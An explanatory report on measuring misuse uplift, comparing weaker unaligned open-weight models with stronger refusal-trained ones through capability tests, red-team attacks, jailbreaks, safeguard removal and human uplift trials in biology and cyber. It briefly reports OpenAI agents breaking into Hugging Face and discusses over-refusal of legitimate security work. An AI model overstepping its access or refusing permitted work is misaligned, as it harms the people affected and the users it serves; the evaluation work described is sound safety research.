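# Comparing misuse uplift from weaker unaligned models and stronger aligned models

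## The two kinds of model and why evaluators compare them

Misuse uplift is the increase in a person's success at a harmful task that comes from using an AI model. Researchers study it mainly for biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, where a general-purpose model might supply expertise that a would-be attacker lacks. The attacker can use a weaker unaligned model, a stronger aligned model, or both. The unaligned model is less capable but complies with harmful requests, because nobody trained it to refuse or because someone has removed that training. The aligned model is more capable, but its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests and usually adds filters and account monitoring.

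The comparison bears on practical decisions. A company that sells access to a strong model must decide how much to spend on safeguards, the measures that keep harmful users from exploiting the model's abilities. That spending achieves little if a free download would serve an attacker equally well. A company about to publish a model must judge how much it would add to what people can already get. Both decisions became harder in 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies, records that several developers released new models with extra safeguards that year because their own testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

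### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how well a model performs tasks that would matter to someone attempting serious harm. Evaluators usually use proxy tasks, such as answering questions about laboratory technique or finding flaws in software, rather than the harmful act itself. They then infer from the results what the model could contribute to that act.

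By late 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced systems in this way. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes methods that differ considerably in cost and realism. The cheapest are question sets that a program can mark. AISI's biology and chemistry sets each hold more than 280 open-ended questions, and specialists with doctorates score about 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Longer tasks require the model to produce a complete piece of work, such as a written laboratory procedure, which graders mark on a ten-point scale of feasibility. In cybersecurity tests, AISI places the model in a simulated computer network and records how many stages of an attack it completes without human guidance. The most direct method is the human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with a model while a control group has only the internet.

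All these scores depend on elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into drawing out the model's best performance. When AISI staff spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around one leading model, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A low score may therefore mean that the evaluator put too little effort into elicitation.

Evaluators test safeguards separately from ability. They send requests that the model ought to refuse and count the refusals, or they time how long experts take to get past the protections. Refusals would spoil a measurement of ability, so developers often run ability tests on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that they keep in-house.

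### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through an app or an API. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, run them privately and modify them. People often call such models "open source", but that term properly implies more, including the release of training code and data under a permissive licence. Meta's Llama models, for example, have public weights but a restrictive licence. The distinction matters little for misuse, because an adversary who has the weights can run and modify the model.

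People disagree about whether to publish model weights because doing so has real benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. With open weights, people without that money can adapt one to a minority language or a hospital's notes, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. Outsiders can also do safety research on models close to the frontier, as they did after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025.

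### Which safeguards survive publication

The developer of a closed model can combine several layers of protection. In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests until it usually declines them. Classifiers are separate programs that read the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block what looks dangerous. The developer can also monitor an account's activity over time and ban a user whose requests form a suspicious pattern. If a weakness comes to light, the developer can patch it or withdraw the model. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but the developer of a closed model can still watch for attacks and respond to them.

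Most of these safeguards are lost when the weights become public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the losses. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, but anyone running their own copy can leave the classifier off. Monitoring and bans only work when requests pass through a central service, which a private copy doesn't use. Developers also can't withdraw a model once others have copies. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update of its closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, it restored the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delist a model, which deters casual users, but people who already have copies can keep and share them.

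An open-weight model keeps its refusal training when it is released and may well decline a harmful request, but that training is easy to undo. Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, because a user can retrain the model or delete the parts of the software that restrain it. AISI describes the removal of refusals as cheap and the techniques as basic. Bengio and colleagues add that many users lack the skill or the incentive to do this, but one skilled person can do it and share the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

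Filtering training data is a partial exception. Unlike the other protections, it reduces what the model can do without changing how readily it complies. If a developer removes dangerous material before training, the model never learns it, so an adversary has no hidden knowledge to unlock. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. But according to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work when it removes a whole scientific domain and to work poorly on narrow topics, and one attempt on gpt-oss had little effect. Nobody has shown that it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, which draw on the same knowledge. A determined user can also try to teach the model the missing material.

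### What "aligned" means here

The labels "weak-but-unaligned" and "strong-but-aligned" come from *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025). The strong model refuses harmful requests when a user makes them directly, while the weak model complies but is substantially less capable. "Aligned" here describes the model's observable refusal behavior.

Elsewhere in AI safety, "aligned" has a broader meaning. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. This covers its conduct in every situation, including those where no user wants anything harmful, so a model could refuse every question about weapons and still be misaligned. "Unaligned" also doesn't imply malice. A model without refusals is useful to a poisoner because it helps him as readily as it helps a chemistry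 student.

The labels also do not match "open" and "closed" exactly. Brown and colleagues asked several closed models fifty harmful multiple-choice biology questions without disguising them. GPT-5 answered correctly about 1% of the time because it refused nearly everything, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly about 65% of the time. Both were commercial models from large American companies, but only GPT-5 behaved like an aligned model on these questions.

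"Weaker" and "stronger" are also relative labels, and they soon go out of date. The weak model in most of Brown and colleagues' tests was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The best open-weight models of late 2026 score higher on general tests than any of the strong models in that paper.

### Willingness and capability

A model is useful to an adversary only if it complies with their requests and is capable of fulfilling them. The weaker unaligned model complies but isn't capable enough, while the stronger aligned model is capable enough but refuses.

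GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in 2026, is an example of a weaker unaligned model. It refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

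The stronger model's unrestricted capability is how well it does a task when no safeguard interferes, while its reachable capability is how well an adversary can do the task with the model as the company offers it. The gap between the two varies by subject, and AISI found the protections against biological misuse much harder to get past than those in most other areas. For a weaker model with no safeguards left, there is no gap.

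An adversary would most like a fully capable model that complies with harmful requests. AI companies have such models internally, in the form of helpful-only versions, and an outsider could obtain an equivalent by stealing a closed model's weights and removing its refusals. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

Someone who chooses the weaker model now gives up some months of progress in capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in November 2026, 64 days after the first publicly available closed model with an equal score on a general index. The gap is wider on cyber tasks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the top open-weight model on those tasks,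 GLM-5.3, matches the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. These figures compare release dates and test scores, and a few months may matter a great deal or hardly at all for a particular harmful task. If a comparable open-weight model soon follows a closed one, safeguards on the closed model mostly give defenders time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", before the ability becomes cheap and widely available.

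### Why separate tests do not settle the choice

Brown and colleagues argue that, with commonly used tests, evaluators can't compare the two kinds of model just by measuring each model's ability and how often it refuses, then combining the results.

Ability tests tend to contain questions that are related to misuse but not harmful in themselves. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 both had strong refusal training, yet they answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading set. A high score on that set shows that a model knows a lot of relevant science, but not whether it would share that knowledge with someone who clearly intended harm.

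Refusal tests have the opposite defect, because their requests are openly harmful but mostly easy. Brown and colleagues found that an internet search or an unaligned open-weight model could answer most of them. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used refusal test, most of the models they tested scored above 80% after a simple attempt to get past refusals, and relatively weak models did well. When a strong model refuses such a request, the adversary can usually get the answer quickly elsewhere.

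Because the two tests use different questions, their results can't be combined by arithmetic. Suppose there are a hundred harmful tasks. The stronger model can do 80 of them without safeguards but refuses 90 of the hundred requests, while the weaker model can do 30 and refuses none. How much the stronger model helps an adversary depends on which ten requests get through, so multiplying 80% by 10% to get 8 successes, against the weaker model's 30, can mislead. If all ten concern tasks the weaker model can do, the stronger one adds nothing. If they concern tasks beyond the weaker model, those may be the only tasks the adversary needed help with. The adversary can also ask again, and a refusal rate for single requests is a poor guide to what happens on the tenth attempt.

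A useful comparison therefore needs tasks on which the two options can produce different results. Brown and colleagues looked for questions that weak models get wrong, that safety-trained models refuse, and that a strong model without safeguards can answer. They started with 4,800 machine-written candidates, and about 1% passed every filter. The true share may be somewhat higher, because weak models sometimes guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Even so, the weak models could also answer most of the questions that the safety-trained models refused. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have credited the safeguards with protecting all the refused questions.

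Researchers who agree that the two models should be compared directly still disagree about the result. Some think the weaker model matters more, because nothing stops people from using it. Others think the stronger model matters more, because even partial access to it is more useful than unrestricted use of a weaker one. Work by Brown and colleagues supports the view that the combination matters most, because an adversary who can use both models can achieve more than with the weaker one alone. Sceptics answer that neither model adds much to what search engines, published science and existing tools already provide.

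## What uplift means and what it is measured against

In its simplest form, uplift is a subtraction:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

If 12% of attempts succeed with the model and 5% succeed without it, the uplift is seven percentage points. A person can make a first attempt only once, either with the model or without it, so researchers estimate the two probabilities of success from separate groups of people or have software make the attempts.

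This definition leaves open what the adversary uses in place of the model. Brown and colleagues fill the gap with a weaker unaligned model. For a set of harmful tasks T, they define misuse uplift as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

The first term, r_attack(T), is the share of the tasks that the adversary completes accurately with the strong model, using whatever method they have to get around its refusals. The second, r_weak(T), is the share that the weak model completes when the adversary asks it directly.

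The first term depends on the adversary's skill as well as on the model, because it measures reachable capability. On Brown and colleagues' fifty biology questions, GPT-5 scored 1.3% with direct requests and 50.6% with the most effective method. The weak model scored close to 25%, the rate for random guessing on four-option questions. GPT-5's uplift was therefore about −24 points for someone who asked openly and +26 points for someone who used the best method. The first figure is negative because a refusal always counts as a failure, while a guess is sometimes right. An adversary with access to both models would keep the weak model's answer, so in practice a negative uplift means that the strong model adds nothing.

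### Differences, ratios and time saved

Subtraction is only one way to compare two success rates. Suppose a model raises the success rate at a hard task from 2% to 4%, and people who succeed need twelve months without the model and six with it. At an easier task, the model raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, and people who succeed need four weeks without it and three with it.

| Measure | Hard task | Easier task | Larger effect |
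|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | 2 points | 20 points | Easier task |
| Ratio of success rates | 2.0 | 1.5 | Hard task |
| Odds ratio | 2.04 | 2.25 | Easier task |
| Time saved | 6 months | 1 week | Hard task |

An evaluator who wants to know how many extra attacks to expect should use the difference in success rates. In a thousand attempts at each task, the model would produce 20 extra successes at the hard task and 200 at the easier one. The evaluator must then weight those figures by harm. If one success at the hard task would do a hundred times as much damage, the two-point gain at that task is more serious.

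Ratios are attractive because nobody knows how often real attackers would succeed. If a model doubles the success rate on a proxy task, an evaluator might assume that it would also double a real attacker's small chance of success. Besides relying on this assumption, ratios work poorly when the control group's success rate is low or high. If only one person in the control group succeeds, one more success in that group would halve the ratio. If 60% of the control group succeed, no model can raise the rate by more than a factor of 1.67.

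An odds ratio compares odds, meaning successes divided by failures, and readers easily mistake it for a ratio of success rates. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, but that figure is an odds ratio. The success rates were about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a difference of about 12 percentage points, so novices with models succeeded about three and a half times as often.

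Time saved matters even when success rates stay the same. Brown and colleagues point out that an adversary with an exact copy of a company's model could still gain from using the company's own service if the service runs a hundred times faster. In a trial with a deadline, some of the time saved will appear as extra successes, because people who would have finished late now finish in time.

### The choice of baseline

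The baseline can change the result as much as the measure does. Without a baseline, uplift is just the model's score, which includes credit for anything the adversary could have found in a textbook.

Most trials use the internet as the baseline. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, justifies this by saying that evaluators should compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative. A few years ago that was plausibly a search engine. Capable open-weight models are now also easily accessible, so the same reasoning favours including them in the baseline.

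Models can also be compared with human experts. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models mostly trailed experts on public biology question sets in early 2023 and now clearly exceed them on most. This suggests that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on such questions. It doesn't show how much a novice would gain, because the novice still has to ask the right questions and act on the answers.

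Last year's models are a natural baseline for a developer deciding whether a new release needs stronger safeguards than the previous one. But comparing each release only with the one before doesn't show the total increase. If ten releases in a row each add three points, the total increase is thirty points.

The relevant baseline for an adversary choosing between the two kinds of model is the best open-weight model available today. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with several larger open-weight models in place of the small one. The table shows the share of questions each open-weight model answered correctly when asked directly, and the share the adversary answered correctly by combining that model with GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5.

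| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift from GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 | Uplift from Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | +37 points | 81% | +47 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | +10 points | 88% | +20 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 points | 85% | +12 points |

Every row used the same GPT-5 model, yet its uplift ranged from 37 points to nothing measurable, with a margin of error of about six points. Two features of the test affect the exact figures. Llama refused some questions, so an adversary who removed its refusal training would start from a higher baseline and gain less from GPT-5. The test also favors Qwen3-235B, because a Qwen3 model helped set the answer key when Brown and colleagues kept only questions on which it agreed with two other models.

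As the baseline rises, the adversary's total success can rise too. An adversary who combined the small Qwen model with GPT-5 answered about half the questions correctly, while one with Qwen3-235B answered 73% without GPT-5. GPT-5's uplift fell to zero because the adversary no longer needed it, so a strong model can provide little uplift even when the danger is high.

A single document can raise the baseline in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models did better than novices with only the internet on seven of eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, a virology design problem, they gave every participant the key scientific paper. Novices without models scored 58%, and novices with them scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models help most with finding the paper, which participants no longer had to do. The evidence is weaker because the instructions to participants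 mistakenly left out a section and some models refused to help.

### Trials with human participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial in which fifty biology students and fifty experts with doctorates and laboratory experience completed written tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use only web search, and the other half could also use GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. None of the results were statistically significant, according to the news site Quartz.

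Anthropic ran trials on a more openly harmful task, in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI developers, describes groups of eight to ten contractors, whose plans the consultancy Deloitte graded against a detailed rubric. It lists no such trial for the other six companies. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. With groups this small, however, one or two unusually able people could shift the average considerably.

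A good plan still leaves much practical work to do, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested people on such work. In the study, four researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common, harmless procedure with bacteria over three days. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

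The Los Alamos researchers doubt that trials like theirs should aim for statistical significance. They call uplift "not well defined" and argue that evaluators should first specify an adversary and a goal. The right measure might be whether a lone amateur finishes, or how much someone makes if they need a certain quantity. They also advise choosing a procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task that most of the control group can do leaves little room for uplift to appear.

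*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. With little guidance, they worked on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

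The main test was whether participants completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

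Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model added after the fact. They estimated that AI access multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. For the three-task sequence, the same model gave a multiplier of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The multiplier would be almost 3 if a 1.42-fold gain on each of the three tasks compounded.

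Other measures favoured the AI group more clearly. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A success rate at the end of eight weeks does not measure this kind of progress, which could matter to an adversary with no deadline.

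Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects on work that participants could do at a computer. Their 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or completed programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, enough for novices with models to beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this doesn't mean the novices had become more capable than the experts.

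The gap between these two trials is more likely to come from the kind of work involved than from the strength of the models. Both trials used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants can copy a written answer almost directly from a model, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models also often gave wrong answers on the cloning task, and novices may not know enough to recognise them.

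Novices also didn't make full use of the models on computer-based tasks. On two of Zhang and colleagues' question sets, novices using models scored 25% and 42%, while the models alone scored 49% and 61%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Users with more practice might therefore gain more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed and suggests the effect may depend on what users already know.

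### Which option each trial tested

A trial can help compare a weaker unaligned model with a stronger aligned one only by showing how much uplift participants got from the model they used, with the safeguards it had.

| Trial | Model | Safeguards | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Limited, in a research version that only the experts received | Written answers about a biological threat |
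| Anthropic | Claude | Removed | Written plan for acquiring a weapon |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1 | Apparently those of the ordinary product | Harmless laboratory work |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mid-2025 | Classifiers off, refusal training apparently still in place | Harmless laboratory work |
| Zhang and colleagues | Leading models from the same companies, mid-2025 | On | Computer-based biology tests |

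Anthropic's trial and the expert half of OpenAI's came closest to measuring unrestricted capability. Outsiders can't normally get a strong model without restrictions, but an open-weight model with the same ability and no refusals should help them about as much. Open-weight models tend to match closed ones on general tests within months, so these trials also give some idea of how much help a weaker unaligned model will soon offer.

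The other three trials used strong models with some or all of their safeguards, but they show little about how well those safeguards work. The two laboratory trials used harmless procedures, which safeguards are not meant to block. In the third trial, by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. This does not justify the researchers' conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce misuse, because many participants may never have triggered one. They answered test questions on sensitive subjects, and models with strong refusal training answer many such questions freely, as Brown and colleagues found with Claude.

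None of the five trials gave one group a weaker unaligned model and another a stronger aligned one. An evaluator cannot make that comparison using results from separate trials, because the participants, tasks, deadlines and marking all differ. A proper test would need at least three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and an unaligned open-weight model, and one with the internet and a strong model as its developer sells it. A fourth group could have both models.

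Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 30%, researchers would need about 290 people in each group by a standard calculation. Hong and colleagues had about 75. Choosing the task is even harder. A harmless task wouldn't trigger the strong model's safeguards, so the model would behave as if it had none, but a task that did trigger them could teach volunteers something dangerous. A closely supervised written exercise, like Anthropic's, avoids some of the danger, but it measures planning, not the laboratory work that seems to hold novices back.

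### Language models as stand-ins for novices

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by replacing the novice with a language model. Brown and colleagues propose a helpful-only model as a cheap, imperfect substitute. In a cyberattack, for example, a weak model might roughly match a person with beginner-to-intermediate programming skills who does the easier steps and gives the rest to a stronger model.

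This approach lets an evaluator repeat the test many times with exactly the same "person" and ask openly harmful questions without teaching a volunteer the answers. It also makes the source of an improvement easier to trace. When Brown and colleagues put their small Qwen model through the same procedure without a strong model, it scored between 28% and 33%, only slightly better than guessing. Most of the improvement with a strong model must therefore have come from that model's answers.

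A software stand-in can't show whether a person could carry out the instructions, because it does no physical work and doesn't spend eight weeks learning from failed experiments. Even on written tasks, its results can be better or worse than a person's. Zhang and colleagues' novices often did worse than the models they were using, which suggests that software that faithfully passed answers along would overstate what people gain. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, so the people contributed something that a stand-in might miss.

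The stand-in's score may also be too low a baseline. Brown and colleagues selected their questions partly because the small Qwen model got them wrong, and that model had no internet access. A real novice could search the web and might already know some of the answers. Subtracting Qwen's near-chance score would then exaggerate the strong model's uplift to that person.

In Brown and colleagues' formula, the weak model also serves as both the tool an adversary could use instead and a substitute for the adversary, and a result means something different in each case. For example, GPT-5 gave zero uplift over Qwen3-235B. If Qwen3-235B is the alternative tool, anyone who can download and run it gains nothing from GPT-5 on these questions. If it represents the adversary, the result applies only to someone who already knows enough to answer 73% of them, and a real beginner might gain a great deal.

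Stand-ins are therefore better for ranking models than for estimating what a person would gain. If an evaluator tests two strong models with the same stand-in and questions, some of the stand-in's peculiarities will affect both scores equally and cancel out in the comparison. But those peculiarities will still distort a single score used to predict how many more novices would succeed.

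## What the stronger model can do and what its safeguards let through

A strong model can score very differently on the same harmful tasks depending on which safeguards are running. To measure the safeguards' effect, evaluators run up to three tests. They test a helpful-only version of the model to measure its unrestricted capability. They openly ask the version customers receive for harmful help. They also have red-teamers, who act as adversaries, try to get the same help from the protected model by any means they can find.

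### Three measurements of one model

| Test | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | What an adversary could do with stolen weights, or with an open-weight model of equal ability |
| Deployed model, asked directly | What an unskilled or careless adversary gets |
| Deployed model, attacked by red-teamers | What a skilled and persistent adversary gets |

Suppose the helpful-only version of a strong model completes 80 of 100 harmful tasks, and a weaker unaligned model completes 30. The strong model's deployed version completes 5 when a user asks directly and 45 when red-teamers have a week to get around its safeguards. Without safeguards, the strong model would give an adversary 50 percentage points of uplift over the weaker one. With them, it gives no uplift to an adversary who only asks directly and 15 points to one who can match the red-teamers.

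A company that published only the first two scores could claim that its safeguards block 94% of what the model can do, because they stop 75 of the 80 successes. Against the red-teamers, they stop 35 of the 80, or 44%. Brown and colleagues found this kind of gap with their biology questions, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3% when asked directly and 47% under the most effective attack.

A red-team result depends on the team's skill and time, and a failed attempt shows only that this team did not get through. A helpful-only score still depends on how well testers draw out the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the GPT-5.2 models, describes its capability results as a lower bound because further training, longer runs or different tools could bring out more.

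Outside evaluators rarely get a helpful-only model and may have to test one with only some of its safeguards removed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the abilities of three closed American models with their system-level safeguards (protections around the model, such as classifiers) switched off. The models kept their refusal training, so any refusals during the tests would have lowered their scores.

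For an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, "as deployed" can mean the developer's hosted service or the downloaded model. CAISI ran the downloaded model on its own servers without added protections, as an adversary probably would. Testing through Z.ai's hosted service might produce more refusals, but an adversary doesn't need to use that service.

### Refusal or inability

A deployed model may do badly on a harmful task because it refused, because it didn't know how to do the task, or because it refused some parts and failed at others. An adversary who bypasses the refusals gets help only with the parts the model is able to do.

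The GPT-5.2 system card includes a multiple-choice biology test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists learn at the bench and seldom write down. OpenAI built the test with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published the questions, so models can't have memorised the answers. A panel of experts answering by consensus scored 80%, and an individual scientist at the 80th percentile scored 63%. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering, scored between these two results and did worse than earlier OpenAI models.

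The decline came from refusals. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 83.33%, which is above the expert consensus. The two ways of counting set limits on what the model could do without refusing:

share answered correctly ≤ unrestricted score ≤ share answered correctly + share refused

The upper limit assumes that the model would have got every refused question right, which is unlikely. Since the limits fall on either side of 80%, the test can't show whether the model would beat the expert panel. Testing a helpful-only version could have shown whether it would.

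Some evaluators score only the questions a model answers. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and refuses 15, it scores 82%. That figure estimates unrestricted capability well only if the refused questions were about as hard as the others. But models tend to refuse the most sensitive questions, which may well be harder.

The uncertainty had little practical effect because OpenAI already treated the model as having "High" biological and chemical capability, the level at which its policy requires extra safeguards. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the GPT-5.2 models could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but judged that they were close to being able to. If OpenAI had been relying on the test to justify weaker safeguards, the model's refusals could have made it look safe enough for them.

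A model that fails because it lacks the ability behaves differently from one that refuses. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and tested it on a suite of simulated multi-step attacks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved none of them. It often surveyed the target or completed an early stage of the attack, then failed to build on that progress in the remaining steps. The model evidently was not refusing, so removing its refusal training would probably do little to improve the result.

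Safeguards cause some poor answers even when the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 to hold back operational detail when users ask for help with cyber abuse, and then found that its answers to high-risk requests with both defensive and offensive uses had become slightly less concrete. A grader who only checks for refusals would count such an answer as full compliance. A service may also pass a flagged request to a less capable model, in which case the score reflects that model's performance. To separate these causes, an evaluator has to record for every task whether the model refused, whether a filter was triggered and whether the answer was any good.

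### SaferAI's assessment of GLM-5.2

In August 2026, SaferAI compared the open model GLM-5.2 with two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported that SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the other two on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

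GLM-5.2 refused none of these tasks, so its scores reflect its ability, given SaferAI's elicitation. For Opus 4.7, the unfinished benchmark shows that someone who gives the model offensive-cyber tasks the way SaferAI did will get very little help. This protects against adversaries who don't know how to try anything else.

But an unfinished benchmark doesn't provide a capability score. If SaferAI had counted every refusal as a failure, Opus 4.7 would have looked bad at hacking. If it had scored only the tasks the model didn't refuse, the score would have come from a few tasks, probably the most harmless in the set. So the claim that GLM-5.2 is a few months behind Opus 4.7 on cyber tasks needs other evidence.

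Two government institutes have compared the cyber abilities of open-weight and closed models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, level with closed models released four to seven months before them. SaferAI's estimate is consistent with both.

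GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that CAISI gave it, each of which had a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI set that involved building working exploits for known software flaws, without an openly malicious purpose.

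Together, the results suggest that GLM-5.2's refusals depend more on the stated intent of a request than on how dangerous the work is. SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, seem to have been among the requests it permits. The choice of benchmark therefore affects comparisons with stronger models, since GLM-5.2 would have looked well protected on openly malicious requests but looks entirely unprotected on technical tasks. Neither kind of benchmark covers an adversary who has removed the refusal training, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

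CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test scored compliance and detail but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a fluent wrong answer would have scored as well as a correct one.

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded more broadly that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". He is right that a weaker model can offer a careless adversary more help than a stronger one that refuses. Whether it also offers more to a skilled adversary depends on how well the stronger model resists red-teamers, which SaferAI's refusal counts don't measure. That resistance varies a good deal among closed models. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each effective on many different requests,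 in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model that refuses a whole cyber benchmark will probably also refuse some legitimate security work, so not every refusal is a success for the safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

### The same weights under different safeguards

SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7, which differ in both ability and safeguards, so a difference between their results could come from either. An evaluator can isolate the effect of safeguards by testing the same model under different safeguards.

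When a developer offers the same weights under two sets of safeguards, as Anthropic has done with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, an evaluator can give both versions the same tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts. Any difference in results larger than chance must then come from the safeguards.

Comparing two versions with identical weights still doesn't reveal the full effect of the safeguards. Refusal training changes the weights, so both versions have the same refusal training. The comparison measures the effect of filters and other outside protections, but not the effect of the model's own refusals. To measure that as well, an evaluator needs a helpful-only version, which has different weights.

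CAISI used a similar design to test Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, turning their system-level safeguards off to measure ability and on to measure protection. The ability tests included ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model receives a vulnerable version of the software and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can, earning partial credit for each step towards full control. CAISI also used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string of text.

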